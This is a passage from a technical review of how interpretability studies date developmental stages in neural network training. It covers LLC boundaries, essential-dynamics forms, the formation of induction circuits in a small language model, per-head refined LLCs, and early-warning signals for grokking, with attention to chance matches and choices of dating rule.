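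Hoogland and colleagues give each form an influence range, the stretch of training during which the network's outputs stay at a nearly constant distance from the form. For the form at 34,500, the range runs from 30,000 to 40,000, with the LLC boundary at its edge. For the form at 106,100, it runs from 90,000 to 125,000, ending 1,000 steps before the LLC boundary. The other two LLC boundaries are clearly outside the ranges of their forms. These ranges describe how long an event lasted, and a confidence interval for its date could be much narrower or wider.

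### A reporting protocol

A study that compares stage detectors could make its agreement much easier to judge by following these steps:

1. Fix the dating rules, the pairing rule, the time axis and the main tolerance window before comparing any dates. The window should be at least one checkpoint interval wide and less than half the smallest spacing between boundaries. Near the boundary at 40,000 in the regression run, this allows factors between about 1.14 and 1.59.
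2. Publish every date with its interval, including those that match nothing.
3. Give precision, recall and F1 for the main window, and plot the number of matches against window width in both steps and ratios. Add covering in both directions if the claim is about stages and not only their boundaries.
4. List the signed offset of each pair, and state what event each rule marks.
5. Estimate how many matches would occur by chance, ideally by running the same detectors on simulated curves that have no stages.
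6. Repeat the comparison on several training runs, and pair dates only within a run.

Repetition matters most for claims that one signal leads another. Hoogland and colleagues trained regression transformers from five seeds and found the same order of stages each time, with small shifts in the dates, but their table of forms covers only one of these runs. If ED came before the LLC at the 40,000 boundary in all five runs, that would be much better evidence of a lead than any score from a single run, because the probability would be only 1 in 32 if either order were equally likely in each run.

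## A small language model: two signals and the behaviour behind them

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small language model and used the same two detectors to date its stages. Researchers already understood one mechanism that such models learn, so the stage boundaries can be compared with when that mechanism develops, as well as with each other.

The model is a transformer with about 3.4 million weights. It has two attention layers of eight heads each, without the feed-forward layers that normally follow them. It reads up to 1,024 tokens at a time, from a vocabulary of 5,000. The design follows *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which studied how such models learn to repeat earlier text. Training ran for 50,000 steps on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The learning rate stayed constant, so changes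 in it can't explain any of the stage boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 10 steps and used one every 100 steps for most of their analysis.

### Two forms for four boundaries

The LLC rule gives four boundaries, and ED gives two forms.

| LLC boundary | LLC curve at that point | ED form | Offset (ED minus LLC) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | Pause in a rise | None | – | – |
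| 6,500 | Peak | 7,000 | +500 | 1.08 |
| 8,500 | Trough | None | – | – |
| 17,000 | Pause in a rise | 17,700 | +700 | 1.04 |

Both forms fall within a factor of 1.1 of an LLC boundary, whereas the closest form and boundary in the regression run differed by a factor of 1.16. With the LLC dates as the reference, ED has a precision of 1, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67.

Two matches this close are unlikely to occur by chance. Hoogland and colleagues did not look for forms late in the run, so the random dates for a fair comparison should come from a shorter range, such as steps 100 to 25,000. Two dates drawn uniformly in log time from that range have about a 1.4% chance of matching two different boundaries within a factor of 1.1. If the dates are drawn uniformly in steps and the window is 700 steps, the chance is about 4%. Both figures are somewhat too low because the window sizes were based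 on the observed gaps. In log time, however, the match is clearly better evidence than the one in the regression run, where the comparable chance was 11%.

ED lags the LLC at both boundaries, whereas in the regression run it led at three of the four boundaries. Part of the lag at step 17,000 may come from the time axis. The LLC only pauses there, so a rule that used ordinary steps would place the boundary later, closer to the form. The form's date wouldn't change, because it depends only on the shape of the smoothed curve.

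The LLC boundaries also fall at a different point in the forms' influence ranges than they did in the regression run. There, the boundaries at 40,000 and 126,000 came at the end of a range. In the language model, the ranges run from 6,500 to 10,000 and from 17,500 to 25,000, and the boundaries come at the start of a range or just before it. The toy explanation of forms, in which the network exhausts a quick heuristic, doesn't predict this reversal.

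The first range includes the LLC boundary at step 8,500, which has no form of its own. ED shows one long turn where the LLC curve has a peak and a trough 2,000 steps apart. The missing form at step 900 is harder to explain, because the model's predictions change a lot around then. Smoothing is one possible cause, but the study doesn't give the unit for the ED kernel's early width of 50. If the width is in checkpoints saved every 10 steps, the kernel spans 500 steps and could blur a turn at step 900. Smoothing is an unlikely explanation if the width is in steps.

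### What the forms contain

To see what each form represents, Hoogland and colleagues looked at the tokens where it has its most extreme values.

In the form at step 7,000, the large positive values are mostly at the ends of words, where the next token begins with a space, and many of the large negative values are in the middle of words. A model moving towards this form would predict the start of a new word more often. The researchers describe this as a heuristic to keep words short. In the form at step 17,700, the large positive values often fall on pairs of tokens that appeared together earlier in the text. The model had been learning to predict such repeats during the stage that had just ended.

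The second form is more convincing than the first because the measure based on repeated pairs separates it from the second principal component. By the measure based on new words, the first form looks much like the first principal component, the direction in which the outputs vary most over the whole run, so its content may describe training in general rather than anything particular to step 7,000.

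The definition of a form can also be checked numerically, because each component of the curve must either be at a turning point at the form's date or have the same value as the form. Three components had no turning point nearby, and their values were 109 against 99, −31 against −21, and 33 against 33, so two of the three are off by 10. The same check on the regression run gave differences of 0, 3 and 5. Hoogland and colleagues also plot the distance from the unsmoothed outputs to each form, as further evidence that smoothing did not create the forms. These curves have the flat minimum that a form requires, and the test loss keeps falling smoothly throughout.

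### What the loss shows

The test loss has no clear plateaus, but the rate at which it falls could still change at a boundary. The table shows the average fall per doubling of the step count in each stage.

| Steps | Change in LLC | Change in test loss | Fall in loss per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–900 | +26.4 | −2.33 | – |
| 900–6,500 | +22.5 | −1.22 | 0.43 |
| 6,500–8,500 | −1.57 | −0.18 | 0.46 |
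| 8,500–17,000 | +8.62 | −0.40 | 0.40 |
| 17,000–50,000 | +1.77 | −0.34 | 0.22 |

The LLC changes direction at 6,500 and again at 8,500, but the average speed of the loss hardly changes at either point. That speed roughly halves after 17,000, so someone with only these averages might suspect the last boundary but would have no reason to suspect the two before it.

Hoogland and colleagues mention a noticeable bump in the loss after the LLC falls, a short feature that averages can hide. In this literature, a bump is a period when the loss improves faster than it does before or after. A changepoint program might therefore find a date in the loss curve, but the study gives no such date.

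### Six scores and what they do at each boundary

To find out what the model was learning, Hoogland and colleagues tracked six scores, three for simple statistics of text and three for the mechanism that repeats earlier text.

The bigram score falls as the model's predictions approach the bigram frequencies in the training data. It reaches its minimum at about step 900, 0.3 nats (about 0.43 bits) above the lowest possible value, which is the entropy of those frequencies. By then the model predicts the next token almost as well as is possible from the current token alone.

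The positional embedding is a set of learned vectors that encode where each token is in the text. To measure how much the model relies on it, the researchers set it to zero and recomputed the test loss. Up to step 900, this made almost no difference at any of the 13 text positions they checked. After that, the loss was clearly higher without the embedding.

Position matters for learning n-grams, which are runs of n tokens. The researchers took GPT-2's much larger vocabulary, split its entries into their own shorter tokens, and kept the first 1,000 sequences of each length. An n-gram score of 1 means the model predicts the last token of these sequences no better than it predicts tokens in ordinary text. For sequences of three and four tokens, the score rises to several times that level between steps 900 and 6,500.

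The other three scores concern the induction circuit, the mechanism that lets the model repeat a phrase it has seen. A previous-token head in the first layer adds information about the previous token to each position. When a token appears for a second time, an induction head in the second layer uses that information to find the token that followed it the first time, and predicts that token again. For example, once the model has read the name "Dursley", split into "D", "urs" and "ley", it can predict "urs" the next time it reads "D" in that text.

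The previous-token score begins to rise after step 6,500 in the two first-layer heads that end up in the circuit, and keeps rising until about step 17,000. The prefix-matching score, which measures attention to a token's earlier appearance, begins to rise after step 8,500 in two second-layer heads. Over the same period, the in-context learning score falls as the model gets better at using earlier text.

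| LLC boundary | What begins | What finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | Use of position, common n-grams | Bigrams |
| 6,500 | Previous-token heads | Nothing clearly dated |
| 8,500 | Induction heads, in-context learning | Nothing clearly dated |
| 17,000 | No change found | Induction circuit |

At 900 and 17,000, the scores fit Hoogland and colleagues' view of a boundary as a point where some structure finishes forming. At 6,500 and 8,500, the clearest changes are beginnings, and the previous-token heads are still forming at 8,500. The study plots the scores as curves and assigns their changes to stages, but it doesn't date each score separately, so we can't calculate an F1 for the scores and the LLC. The revised version says only that the two "roughly coincided".

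### Composition between heads comes first

One measurement starts to change long before the induction heads show their typical attention pattern. Two heads compose when the second reads information from the directions in which the first writes it. Hoogland and colleagues measure this with the score

‖M·W‖ / (‖M‖·‖W‖)

where the matrix W describes what the first-layer head writes and M describes how the second-layer head decides where to look. The bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the writing and reading directions line up. It uses only the weights, so it can change before the model's attention does.

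The two future induction heads begin to compose with first-layer heads soon after step 900, but their prefix-matching scores begin to rise only after step 8,500. The researchers conclude that the foundations of the circuit are in place well before any measurable change in the model's outputs or attention patterns. The outputs change during this period as the model learns n-grams, so the claim makes sense only for changes that come from the circuit itself.

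This early composition differs from the finished circuit. At first, the future induction heads compose with several first-layer heads. In later stages, they keep composing with the two previous-token heads, but their scores with the others fall. A researcher at step 2,000 would also not know which of the eight second-layer heads to follow. The score shows that the circuit formed gradually, but using the score as an early warning would require a way to identify the right heads in advance.

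These results also show how much a lead depends on the choice of probe. The induction circuit starts to develop near the first LLC boundary if researchers date it by composition, but near the second or third if they date it by attention, depending on which half of the circuit they measure.

### Other seeds and a one-layer model

The LLC falls by only 1.57 between steps 6,500 and 8,500, after rising by 48.9. Such a small dip in a single noisy curve could easily be due to chance, so the revised study reports five runs with different initial weights and batch orders. All five show the first four stages, including the one in which the LLC falls. The runs differ mainly after those four stages, and in three of them the last stage splits further.

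The runs with different seeds are good evidence that the LLC boundaries are repeatable, but they don't test whether the signals agree. For these runs, Hoogland and colleagues show the loss and the LLC but not ED or the behavioural scores. The close match between LLC boundaries and forms and the order in which they occur both come from one run.

In a one-layer version of the model, the bigram score also reaches its minimum at step 900, when the model starts to use position and to improve on common n-grams. All three changes again coincide with an LLC boundary. However, there is an earlier LLC boundary at step 400, after which the LLC falls until step 900. None of the scores accounts for the boundary at step 400, and the researchers did not investigate why the LLC falls after it.

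The small vocabulary may partly explain the shared date. Both models use the same 5,000 tokens, far fewer than GPT-2's roughly 50,000, which makes each bigram more common. Hoogland and colleagues think this may make the plateau at step 900 more prominent. With a larger vocabulary, the LLC might level off less clearly and fall outside the rule's tolerance.

### The earlier result from Olsson and colleagues

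Olsson and colleagues had already found several signals changing together in language models. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, in-context learning improved sharply, induction heads formed and the loss curve had a bump. They also applied PCA to the models' losses on individual tokens, and the resulting training path turned abruptly in the same window. The turn appeared only in models with more than one layer, which supports a link with induction heads because they need two layers.

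They chose the window from the slope of the in-context learning score and then observed that the other changes fell inside it. The agreement therefore comes from comparing three signals by eye with a window set by one detector. The token count also doubles between the start and end of the window, so two changes inside it could be far apart and still appear to coincide.

The Hoogland run, measured at a finer resolution, shows that these events can happen at different times. Each step covers about 102,000 tokens, so the induction heads form between roughly 0.9 and 1.7 billion tokens. This is earlier than in the Olsson models, though differences in batch size, vocabulary and learning rate make the token counts hard to compare. Hoogland and colleagues equate the turn that Olsson and colleagues saw with part of their own first form, at step 7,000. By then the previous-token heads have begun to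 form, but the induction heads' attention scores have not started to rise. The form that reflects induction comes more than 10,000 steps later. If the two turns are the same event, the turn in the Olsson models marks an early part of the circuit's formation, before the induction heads themselves form.

The spacing of checkpoints also explains why the turn looked so abrupt. A plot joins neighbouring checkpoints with straight lines. If the path curves gradually between steps 6,500 and 10,000, checkpoints every 100 steps put about 35 points on the bend, so it looks round. Checkpoints every 3,500 steps would put only one or two points there, so it would look like a corner. The turn still appears at higher resolution, but a sharp corner in a sparse plot is not evidence of a sudden change.

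### Were the scores chosen to fit?

One objection is that Hoogland and colleagues already knew the boundaries when they looked for behaviour to explain them. They say openly that they searched for changes that coincide with the stages. With enough scores to choose from, such a search will usually find a match. Suppose an unrelated score changes at a random time, uniform in log time between steps 100 and 25,000. The change has about a 14% chance of falling within a factor of 1.1 of one of the four boundaries. Someone who tried ten such scores would have a 77% chance of at least one match.

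The objection is weaker for the induction circuit. Olsson and colleagues had used the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores two years earlier, and Hoogland and colleagues copied the architecture to study the same mechanism. Hoogland and colleagues had much more freedom in choosing the bigram, n-gram and position scores, but all three also change at an LLC boundary in a second network, the one-layer model, which helps answer the objection. They also found no significant change after step 17,000, so their search did not explain every stage.

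Hoogland and colleagues accept that the right score can easily isolate a stage, and give the bigram score as an example. But they argue that a researcher can choose such a score only after learning that the stage exists and roughly what happens in it. Using the LLC and ED requires no such knowledge, and the revised study calls the LLC an "unsupervised" alternative to scores built for a particular task.

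This is a good argument for using the LLC and ED to discover stages, but it doesn't answer the objection, which is about whether the behavioural scores confirm those stages. The objection applies less to the match between the LLC and ED, since neither signal uses the scores. Both detectors still involve choices, though. The LLC rule has adjustable smoothing and tolerance, and researchers find forms partly by inspecting plots.

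A direct test would fix the six scores and a rule for getting a date from each, then apply them to the other language-model seeds. If runs with an earlier first LLC boundary also had an earlier bigram minimum, the link between the two would be hard to attribute to the choice of score.

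## Whole-model signals against signals from single attention heads

Only four of the small language model's 16 attention heads end up in the induction circuit, but the LLC, the loss and the path of the outputs all describe the whole model. In these signals, changes in different heads can cancel out or be hard to tell apart, and a change in one head can be too small to notice.

Suppose a network has two heads, and the whole-model signal is the sum of the two heads' signals. Head A's signal rises steadily from step 4,000 to step 8,000, and head B's falls steadily from step 6,000 to step 10,000. Each is flat outside its own range.

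| Step | Head A | Head B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| 6,000 | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| 8,000 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

The total is level between steps 6,000 and 8,000. After smoothing, it peaks at step 7,000, so the LLC rule would place a boundary there, but neither head starts or finishes a change at that step. If head B instead fell over the same steps in which head A rises, the total would stay constant and the rule would place no boundary.

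Changes in the same direction can also merge. If both heads' signals rise by the same amount along an S-curve with a width parameter of 1,000 steps, the total shows two separate bursts of change only when their midpoints are more than about 2,630 steps apart. A single head's change may also be small relative to the whole model's. The language model's LLC rises by about 58 over training, so a change of 1 in one head would be less than 2% of that rise.

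Real LLCs add up like this only when the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each head. Heads in a transformer interact, so the example shows what can go wrong but not how often it does.

### The refined LLC

One remedy is to compute the signal for each head separately. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* does this for the same language model, and refines the LLC in two ways:

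- The weight-refined LLC holds every weight outside the chosen head fixed at its checkpoint value and lets only the head's own weights vary.
- The data-refined LLC measures the loss on a different kind of data from the training set, such as computer code.

Researchers can use either refinement alone or both together. Write the checkpoint's weights as (u*, v*), where v* belongs to the chosen head. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings v near v* that keep the loss on the chosen data within ε of its checkpoint value, with u* held fixed. The refined LLC is then

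λ = −lim log₂ [V(ε/2) / V(ε)] as ε → 0

Like the ordinary LLC, this measure is a count of bits, but only for the head's own weights. Its estimator differs from the ordinary one in that each SGLD step moves only those weights, and that both the steps and the average loss use the chosen data. The researchers ran four chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint. They don't know the true values for a transformer, so they trust the ordering of the heads more than the numbers.

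The sampler settings can also move the dates. When the researchers computed the data-refined LLC for the whole model, the fall that normally runs from step 6,500 to 8,500 ran from about 5,500 to 8,000 on several datasets and flattened out on others. They think the data matter less than a change in the setting nβ from 23 to 30. The fall started about 1,000 steps earlier, which is twice the lag between the LLC and ED at the 6,500 boundary, so comparisons of component dates need the same settings throughout.

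### When the heads' curves separate

To find out what each head does, the researchers replaced its output with its average, a procedure called mean ablation, and looked at which predictions got worse. They sorted the heads into four types:

| Type | Heads | Behaviour at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Attend to the token before the current one |
| Current-token | 1 | Attends to the current token |
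| Induction | 2 | Continue a sequence that appeared earlier |
| Multigram | 11 | Predict common sequences, sometimes with gaps, such as "neither … nor" |

The heads' weight-refined LLC curves look similar early in training and then diverge, but heads of the same type keep similar curves. A clustering program given only the LLC curves produced groups that matched these types.

The match is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers chose the number of clusters by eye. Standard measures of cluster quality worked poorly with only eight curves per layer. However, clusters fitted to this run also sorted most heads correctly in three runs with other seeds, which is stronger evidence because the researchers could not adjust the clusters to suit the new runs.

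The study plots the separation as curves and doesn't list dates, so the comparison with the whole-model boundaries is approximate. The clearest difference is at step 6,500, where the whole-model LLC peaks and then dips by 1.57. In some other seeds the whole-model LLC doesn't fall at this point, but the multigram heads' own curves always begin to fall after the n-gram stage, so the change in these heads is more repeatable than the whole-model dip that should reveal it.

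Cancellation would explain this, since a slightly larger rise elsewhere would hide such a small dip. But Hoogland and colleagues found the dip in all five runs of their revised study, so the choice of seeds or sampler settings may also contribute.

The researchers measured loss against the predictions of a one-layer model, which can capture only simple multigrams. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, the resulting refined LLC begins to fall in the first layer's multigram heads while it rises in second-layer heads.

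### Two circuits in one stage

The whole-model LLC has one long rise between its boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000, a stage that Hoogland and colleagues linked to induction heads. The refined curves show that the two induction heads develop at different times. On code, the curve for head 1:7 (layer 1, head 7, both counted from zero) bends and peaks several thousand steps before the curve for head 1:6.

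Ablation supports this order. With head 1:7 removed, the remaining drop in the in-context learning score coincides with the peak for head 1:6, and with head 1:6 removed, it coincides with the peak for head 1:7. When the researchers computed a single refined LLC for both heads together, its critical point coincided with the end of the drop in the model's ordinary in-context learning score. These two combined signals give the same date, but neither shows that there were two events.

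A second circuit develops in the same stage. Until about step 8,500, the multigram heads in both layers memorise simple sequences independently. The first-layer heads then lose some of these sequences and start passing information to the second-layer heads, which begin to handle harder patterns such as nested brackets. The composition scores between the two groups fall between steps 900 and 6,500 and rise again after step 8,500.

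To test this, the researchers ablated the first-layer multigram heads but let the effect reach only head 1:5, which matches brackets. The loss on nested brackets began to rise at about the time they had predicted. The ablation also hurt performance on unnested brackets for a while, but this effect was small by the end of training. Head 0:7 shows the change of role, since it helps to complete words such as "transactions" at step 8,500 and helps with brackets by the end. The induction scores therefore measure only part of what happens in this stage.

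The Hessian trace is a partial check on the LLC. For the whole model, it shows the boundaries at 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. For single heads, it recovers a shared peak in the first-layer multigram heads at around 6,500 or 8,500, and a later peak for head 1:7. These curves are noisy, though, and the researchers couldn't tell whether a second peak for head 1:6 was real. The agreement still has some value because the trace uses curvature at one point while the LLC uses the loss at many nearby points, so the two methods are unlikely to make the same errors.

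In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied the same network with another per-head signal, susceptibility. It measures how a token's loss varies with the overall loss under small random changes to one head's weights. The susceptibilities revealed a structure for predicting spaces and line breaks that the earlier studies had missed. Some of these tokens separated from the rest between steps 900 and 9,000. The main analysis uses only four checkpoints, so it can show the order of events but can't date them precisely. It also places the ends of two stages at steps 9,000 and 17,500, while Hoogland and colleagues place them at 8,500 and 17,000.

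### Splitting the loss

The same problem affects the loss curve, which averages over every token. Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, measured how much of the change in individual tokens' losses cancels out in the average. If Δℓᵢ is the change in loss on token i, their measure is

D = 1 − |Σ Δℓᵢ| / Σ |Δℓᵢ|

D is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and 1 if the changes cancel completely. In models with 14 million to 472 million weights, the fall in loss slows sharply around step 5,000. During this slowdown, D rises from about 0.5 to 0.95, and the average size of the change in a token's loss falls from 0.75 to 0.5. The overall change in loss is the average size times 1 − D, so it drops from 0.375 to 0.025, a factor of 15. Most of that drop comes from cancellation, because individual tokens' losses still change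 a lot but only a twentieth of that change remains after averaging.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, followed individual tokens in more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion weights and up to 300 billion training tokens. They fitted an S-curve to each token's loss:

loss(t) ≈ b + Δ / (1 + exp(k(t − τ)))

Here b is the final level, Δ the size of the drop, k its sharpness and τ its midpoint, called the learning time. The drops have similar shapes but very different learning times. Many happen early, and progressively fewer happen later. Combining one average drop with the spread of learning times closely reproduces the slope of the overall loss. In four tests on a small model, this combination accounted for 95.5% to 98.8% of the variance in the slope.

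A good reconstruction doesn't prove that each token's drop is sudden, because a sum of many gradual S-curves could fit just as well. The fit also returns a midpoint for any token, even one whose loss is mostly noise. An experiment provides better evidence that the learning times carry information. When the researchers gave more weight to training samples with many learning times between steps 2,000 and 3,800, the validation loss fell 11% faster.

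These results complicate the idea of stages. If learning times are spread continuously over training, every token can have a clear learning time even though the model as a whole has no stage boundary. Many of the hidden drops would have to occur together to count as a stage.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such groups. They point out that one token may depend on several skills learned at different times, so even its own loss curve can hide a transition. Their method, POLCA, therefore splits each token's loss by direction in weight space as well. For a direction b and weights that move from θₜ to θₜ₊₁, the share of the loss change on example x is roughly

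(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance from θₜ to θₜ₊₁ along b)

with a correction for curvature. The directions come from the Hessian's steepest directions at successive checkpoints. Adding up the shares gives a curve for each token and direction, and a clustering program then groups tokens with similar curves.

In their main test, the researchers trained a transformer with about 9.5 million weights to add three-digit numbers. They checked whether any cluster isolated the digits that require carrying a 1. They also counted clusters with a "hidden breakthrough", meaning that the average time of change came after step 1,000, when the ordinary loss had levelled off.

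| How the loss is split | Share of carries in the best cluster | Clusters with hidden breakthroughs |
|---|---|---|
| By token only | 51% | 0% |
| By token and single weight | 79% | 1.9% |
| By token and random direction | 90% | 3.1% |
| By token and Hessian direction (POLCA) | 97% | 35.5% |

The random directions are the closest thing to a chance baseline. They identify the carrying skill almost as well as POLCA does but produce very few late dates, so the late dates depend on using Hessian directions.

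That doesn't show that all the late dates are real transitions. The dating rule picks the point where a curve bends upwards most, and every curve has such a point. On a falling loss curve, that point marks the end of a drop, but the study describes it as the start of a breakthrough. A drop that began before step 1,000 could therefore count as hidden. So could a cluster in which 90% of the tokens have a date of 300 and 10% have a date of 8,000, because its average date of 1,070 falls after step 1,000.

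The filtering also favours drops in loss, because for each direction the researchers removed every token whose loss rose along it, almost half of the tokens on average. In a second test, on a 40-million-weight model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of the 26 remaining directions had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical label. Some of these clusters changed suddenly while their ordinary loss curves stayed smooth. The labels make the clusters easier to interpret, but they don't show whether the changes are dated correctly.

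### More curves, more chance matches

Splitting a signal by attention head creates many more dates to compare. As with the behavioural scores, a random date has about a 14% chance of falling within a factor of 1.1 of one of the language model's LLC boundaries. If each of the 16 heads had one random date, about two would match a boundary by chance, and the probability of at least one match would be 91%.

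The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the overall chance of a false match at 5%, the chance for each head would have to be limited to 0.3%. The window around the boundary at step 8,500 would then extend about 18 steps either side, much less than the 100 steps between most of the checkpoints that Hoogland and colleagues analysed.

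Repeating the comparison on other seeds is more practical. For a single head, a random date has about a 0.26% chance of matching in three independent runs. The chance that this happens for at least one of 16 heads is roughly 4%. The refined LLC study relies on replication and ablation and does not correct numerically for the number of curves. Head numbers do not correspond between runs, so researchers have to match heads by type, and should do so without using the dates they want to test.

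*Start Making Sense(s)* (Rivière and Trott, 2025) corrects for the number of comparisons with a false-discovery-rate procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the reported results. The paper studies how models in the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints, learn to separate the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". For each head and checkpoint, Rivière and Trott tested whether attention to the clarifying word was stronger than the head's usual attention to the previous token. The smallest model has 24 heads and was tested at 154 checkpoints, which makes 3,696 tests. Without a correction, about 185 of these would pass a 5% threshold by chance if no head had any real preference.

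They also corrected a separate set of tests that compared each head's attention over training with the model's performance. But this correction can't remove a shared trend, and two curves that both rise during training will be correlated even if they are unrelated. In the smallest model, the logarithm of the training step explained about 85% of the variance in performance, and no head explained more than 77%.

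Their ablation test, which compares the chosen heads with control heads from the same layer, is therefore the stronger evidence. In the smallest model, disabling the chosen heads did clearly more damage than disabling the controls. One chosen head mattered more early in training and another mattered more later, a difference that a whole-model score would not show. In a model with 410 million weights, the extra damage was tiny, and there was none in the layer that performed best.

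Another safeguard is to choose one head and follow it, rather than picking a new head at each checkpoint. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026), which studies a temporary dip below chance in language models' performance, selects a head in the finished model and traces it backwards. In a 160-million-weight model, the head's attention to the relevant word rose from 0.009 at step 2,000, the bottom of the dip, to 0.849 at step 3,000, as performance recovered. Following one head reduces the number of chances to find a match, but it can miss a head that mattered earlier and then changed role.

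Attention heads can change roles during training. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) tracks heads that end up carrying a summary of the task shown in a prompt. Many of them first score about as high on induction as dedicated induction heads, then lose that behaviour as their final role develops. The study found no heads that changed in the opposite direction. Dating the start of induction using only the finished model's induction heads would therefore leave out these temporary ones.

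## Grokking: do geometric signals come before the jump in accuracy?

In grokking, the event a signal should match is clearer than it often is for attention heads, which take on their roles over thousands of steps. The network fits its training data early, does badly on test data for a long time, and then improves until it gets nearly every test example right. Training loss is already low during the wait, so it is little help in predicting when the improvement will come. Several groups have looked instead for a signal in the weights or activations that changes before test accuracy does.

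Most of the experiments train small transformers on modular arithmetic, such as adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by 97. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible pairs and is tested on the rest.

### The commutator defect

Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, follows a signal called the commutator defect, which measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Start from the current weights θ and draw two random batches, A and B. Take a gradient step on A and then one on B. Then go back to θ and take the steps in the opposite order. The defect is

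D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖η g_A‖ · ‖η g_B‖)

where θ_AB and θ_BA are the two end points, g_A and g_B are the gradients at θ, and η is the step size. If the loss is a plain slope, both orders lead to the same place and D is 0. If it is curved, the first step changes the gradient for the second, and the end points differ by roughly η²(H_B g_A − H_A g_B), where H_A and H_B are the Hessians for the two batches. The defect is therefore a relative of the Hessian statistics, but each sample needs only four passes forward and backward through the network.

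Xu reads a rise in D as a rise in curvature. The formula also depends on the size of the gradients, as an example with one weight w shows. Let the two batches have losses ½a(w − p)² and ½b(w − q)². The end points are then η²ab|p − q| apart, and dividing by the two step lengths gives

D = |p − q| / (|w − p| · |w − q|)

The curvatures a and b have cancelled, so D depends on how close the weight is to each batch's minimum. With p = 0 and q = 1, moving w from 11 to 2 raises D from 0.009 to 0.5, a factor of 55, although the curvature is the same everywhere. With many weights the cancellation is less neat, and with the usual classification loss the curvature tends to shrink along with the gradients. Still, part of any rise in the defect could come from memorisation, as the network fits its training batches more closely.

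Onset is defined as the first step at which the defect exceeds both 20 and ten times its early baseline, which is the median of the first three measurements.

### Leads on three tasks

In the main modular arithmetic experiment, Xu trained a two-layer transformer of about 290,000 weights on six operations. Four of them grok, and the other two never do. Xu ran each of the four with three seeds, and in all 12 runs the defect's onset came before test accuracy reached 90%.

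Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, then tried two other tasks. In SCAN (unrelated to the changepoint method of that name), the network turns commands such as "jump twice" into a sequence of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets reads a string and gives the nesting depth at each position. Here the grokking date is the first step at which test accuracy reaches 98% and stays there for three evaluations in a row.

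| Task | Runs with a lead | Grokking step | Lead in steps | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 12 | About 1,900–3,400 | 600–1,600 | 1.27 |
| SCAN | 11 | 1,700–115,000 | 800–112,000 | 1.18 |
| Dyck | 15 | 1,200–68,000 | 200–65,000 | 1.13 |

The wide ranges for SCAN and Dyck come mainly from varying the learning rate. The exponents come from fitting the lead as a constant times a power of the grokking step. Xu concludes from exponents above 1 that the lead grows faster than the grokking step, and that it covers 95% or more of training at the lowest learning rates. The modular arithmetic exponent comes from a separate sweep over learning rates, and the Dyck fit uses 14 of the 15 runs.

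For the 12 modular arithmetic runs, Xu reports a sign test with p = 1/4,096, which assumes that the signal and the jump in accuracy are equally likely to come first. But in grokking, the network by definition memorises before it generalises, so any signal that responds to memorisation will precede the jump in every run. A signal counts as a warning of grokking only if it predicts when the jump will happen better than the time of memorisation does.

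### An early date for one curve and a late date for the other

The onset rule marks the start of the defect's rise, while the 98% rule marks the end of the rise in accuracy. The defect would therefore appear to lead even if the two rose together, as with the S-curve that gave three correct dates.

A later analysis in Xu's paper lets us test how much this matters. It again covers three Dyck seeds and three SCAN seeds, but dates grokking to the first step with 95% accuracy.

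| Run | Defect onset | 95% accuracy | 98%, sustained | Lead to 95% | Lead to 98% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck, seed 42 | 200 | 600 | 2,900 | 400 | 2,700 |
| Dyck, seed 137 | 200 | 1,400 | 4,400 | 1,200 | 4,200 |
| Dyck, seed 2024 | 200 | 1,000 | 7,500 | 800 | 7,300 |
| SCAN, seed 42 | 700 | 3,000 | 6,500 | 2,300 | 5,800 |
| SCAN, seed 137 | 1,700 | 4,000 | 7,000 | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| SCAN, seed 2024 | 1,000 | 2,500 | 7,200 | 1,500 | 6,200 |

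When the lead is measured to 95% accuracy instead of a stable 98%, its average falls from 4,733 to 800 steps on Dyck and from 5,767 to 2,033 on SCAN. Most of the original lead was therefore the time the network took to get from 95% to a stable 98%. The remaining leads are positive, but 95% is also close to the end of the rise in accuracy. Measuring to the start of the rise would shorten them further and could remove the shorter ones.

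In one extreme case, a Dyck run at a high learning rate, accuracy first passed 98% at step 900, then swung up and down and did not stay above 98% until step 11,900. The defect's onset is also at step 900, so the lead is 11,000 steps under the sustained rule and zero under a first-crossing rule. Xu has a good reason for the sustained rule, because a network that keeps losing the ability has not settled on a general solution, but the lead in this run measures how long the instability lasted.

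This problem affects the modular arithmetic leads less, since 90% is a lower threshold and the transition is cleaner. Xu also plots the curves and describes the defect as rising before test accuracy in every grokking run. That is better evidence of a real lead than the tables for the other two tasks, though it depends on reading a graph.

### The order of events changes with the task

Xu also applied PCA to the path of the attention weights, whereas essential dynamics uses the outputs. In modular arithmetic, a single direction accounts for 68–83% of the variation along the path. The follow-up repeatedly computes this share from all the checkpoints so far and identifies the step at which it starts to fall.

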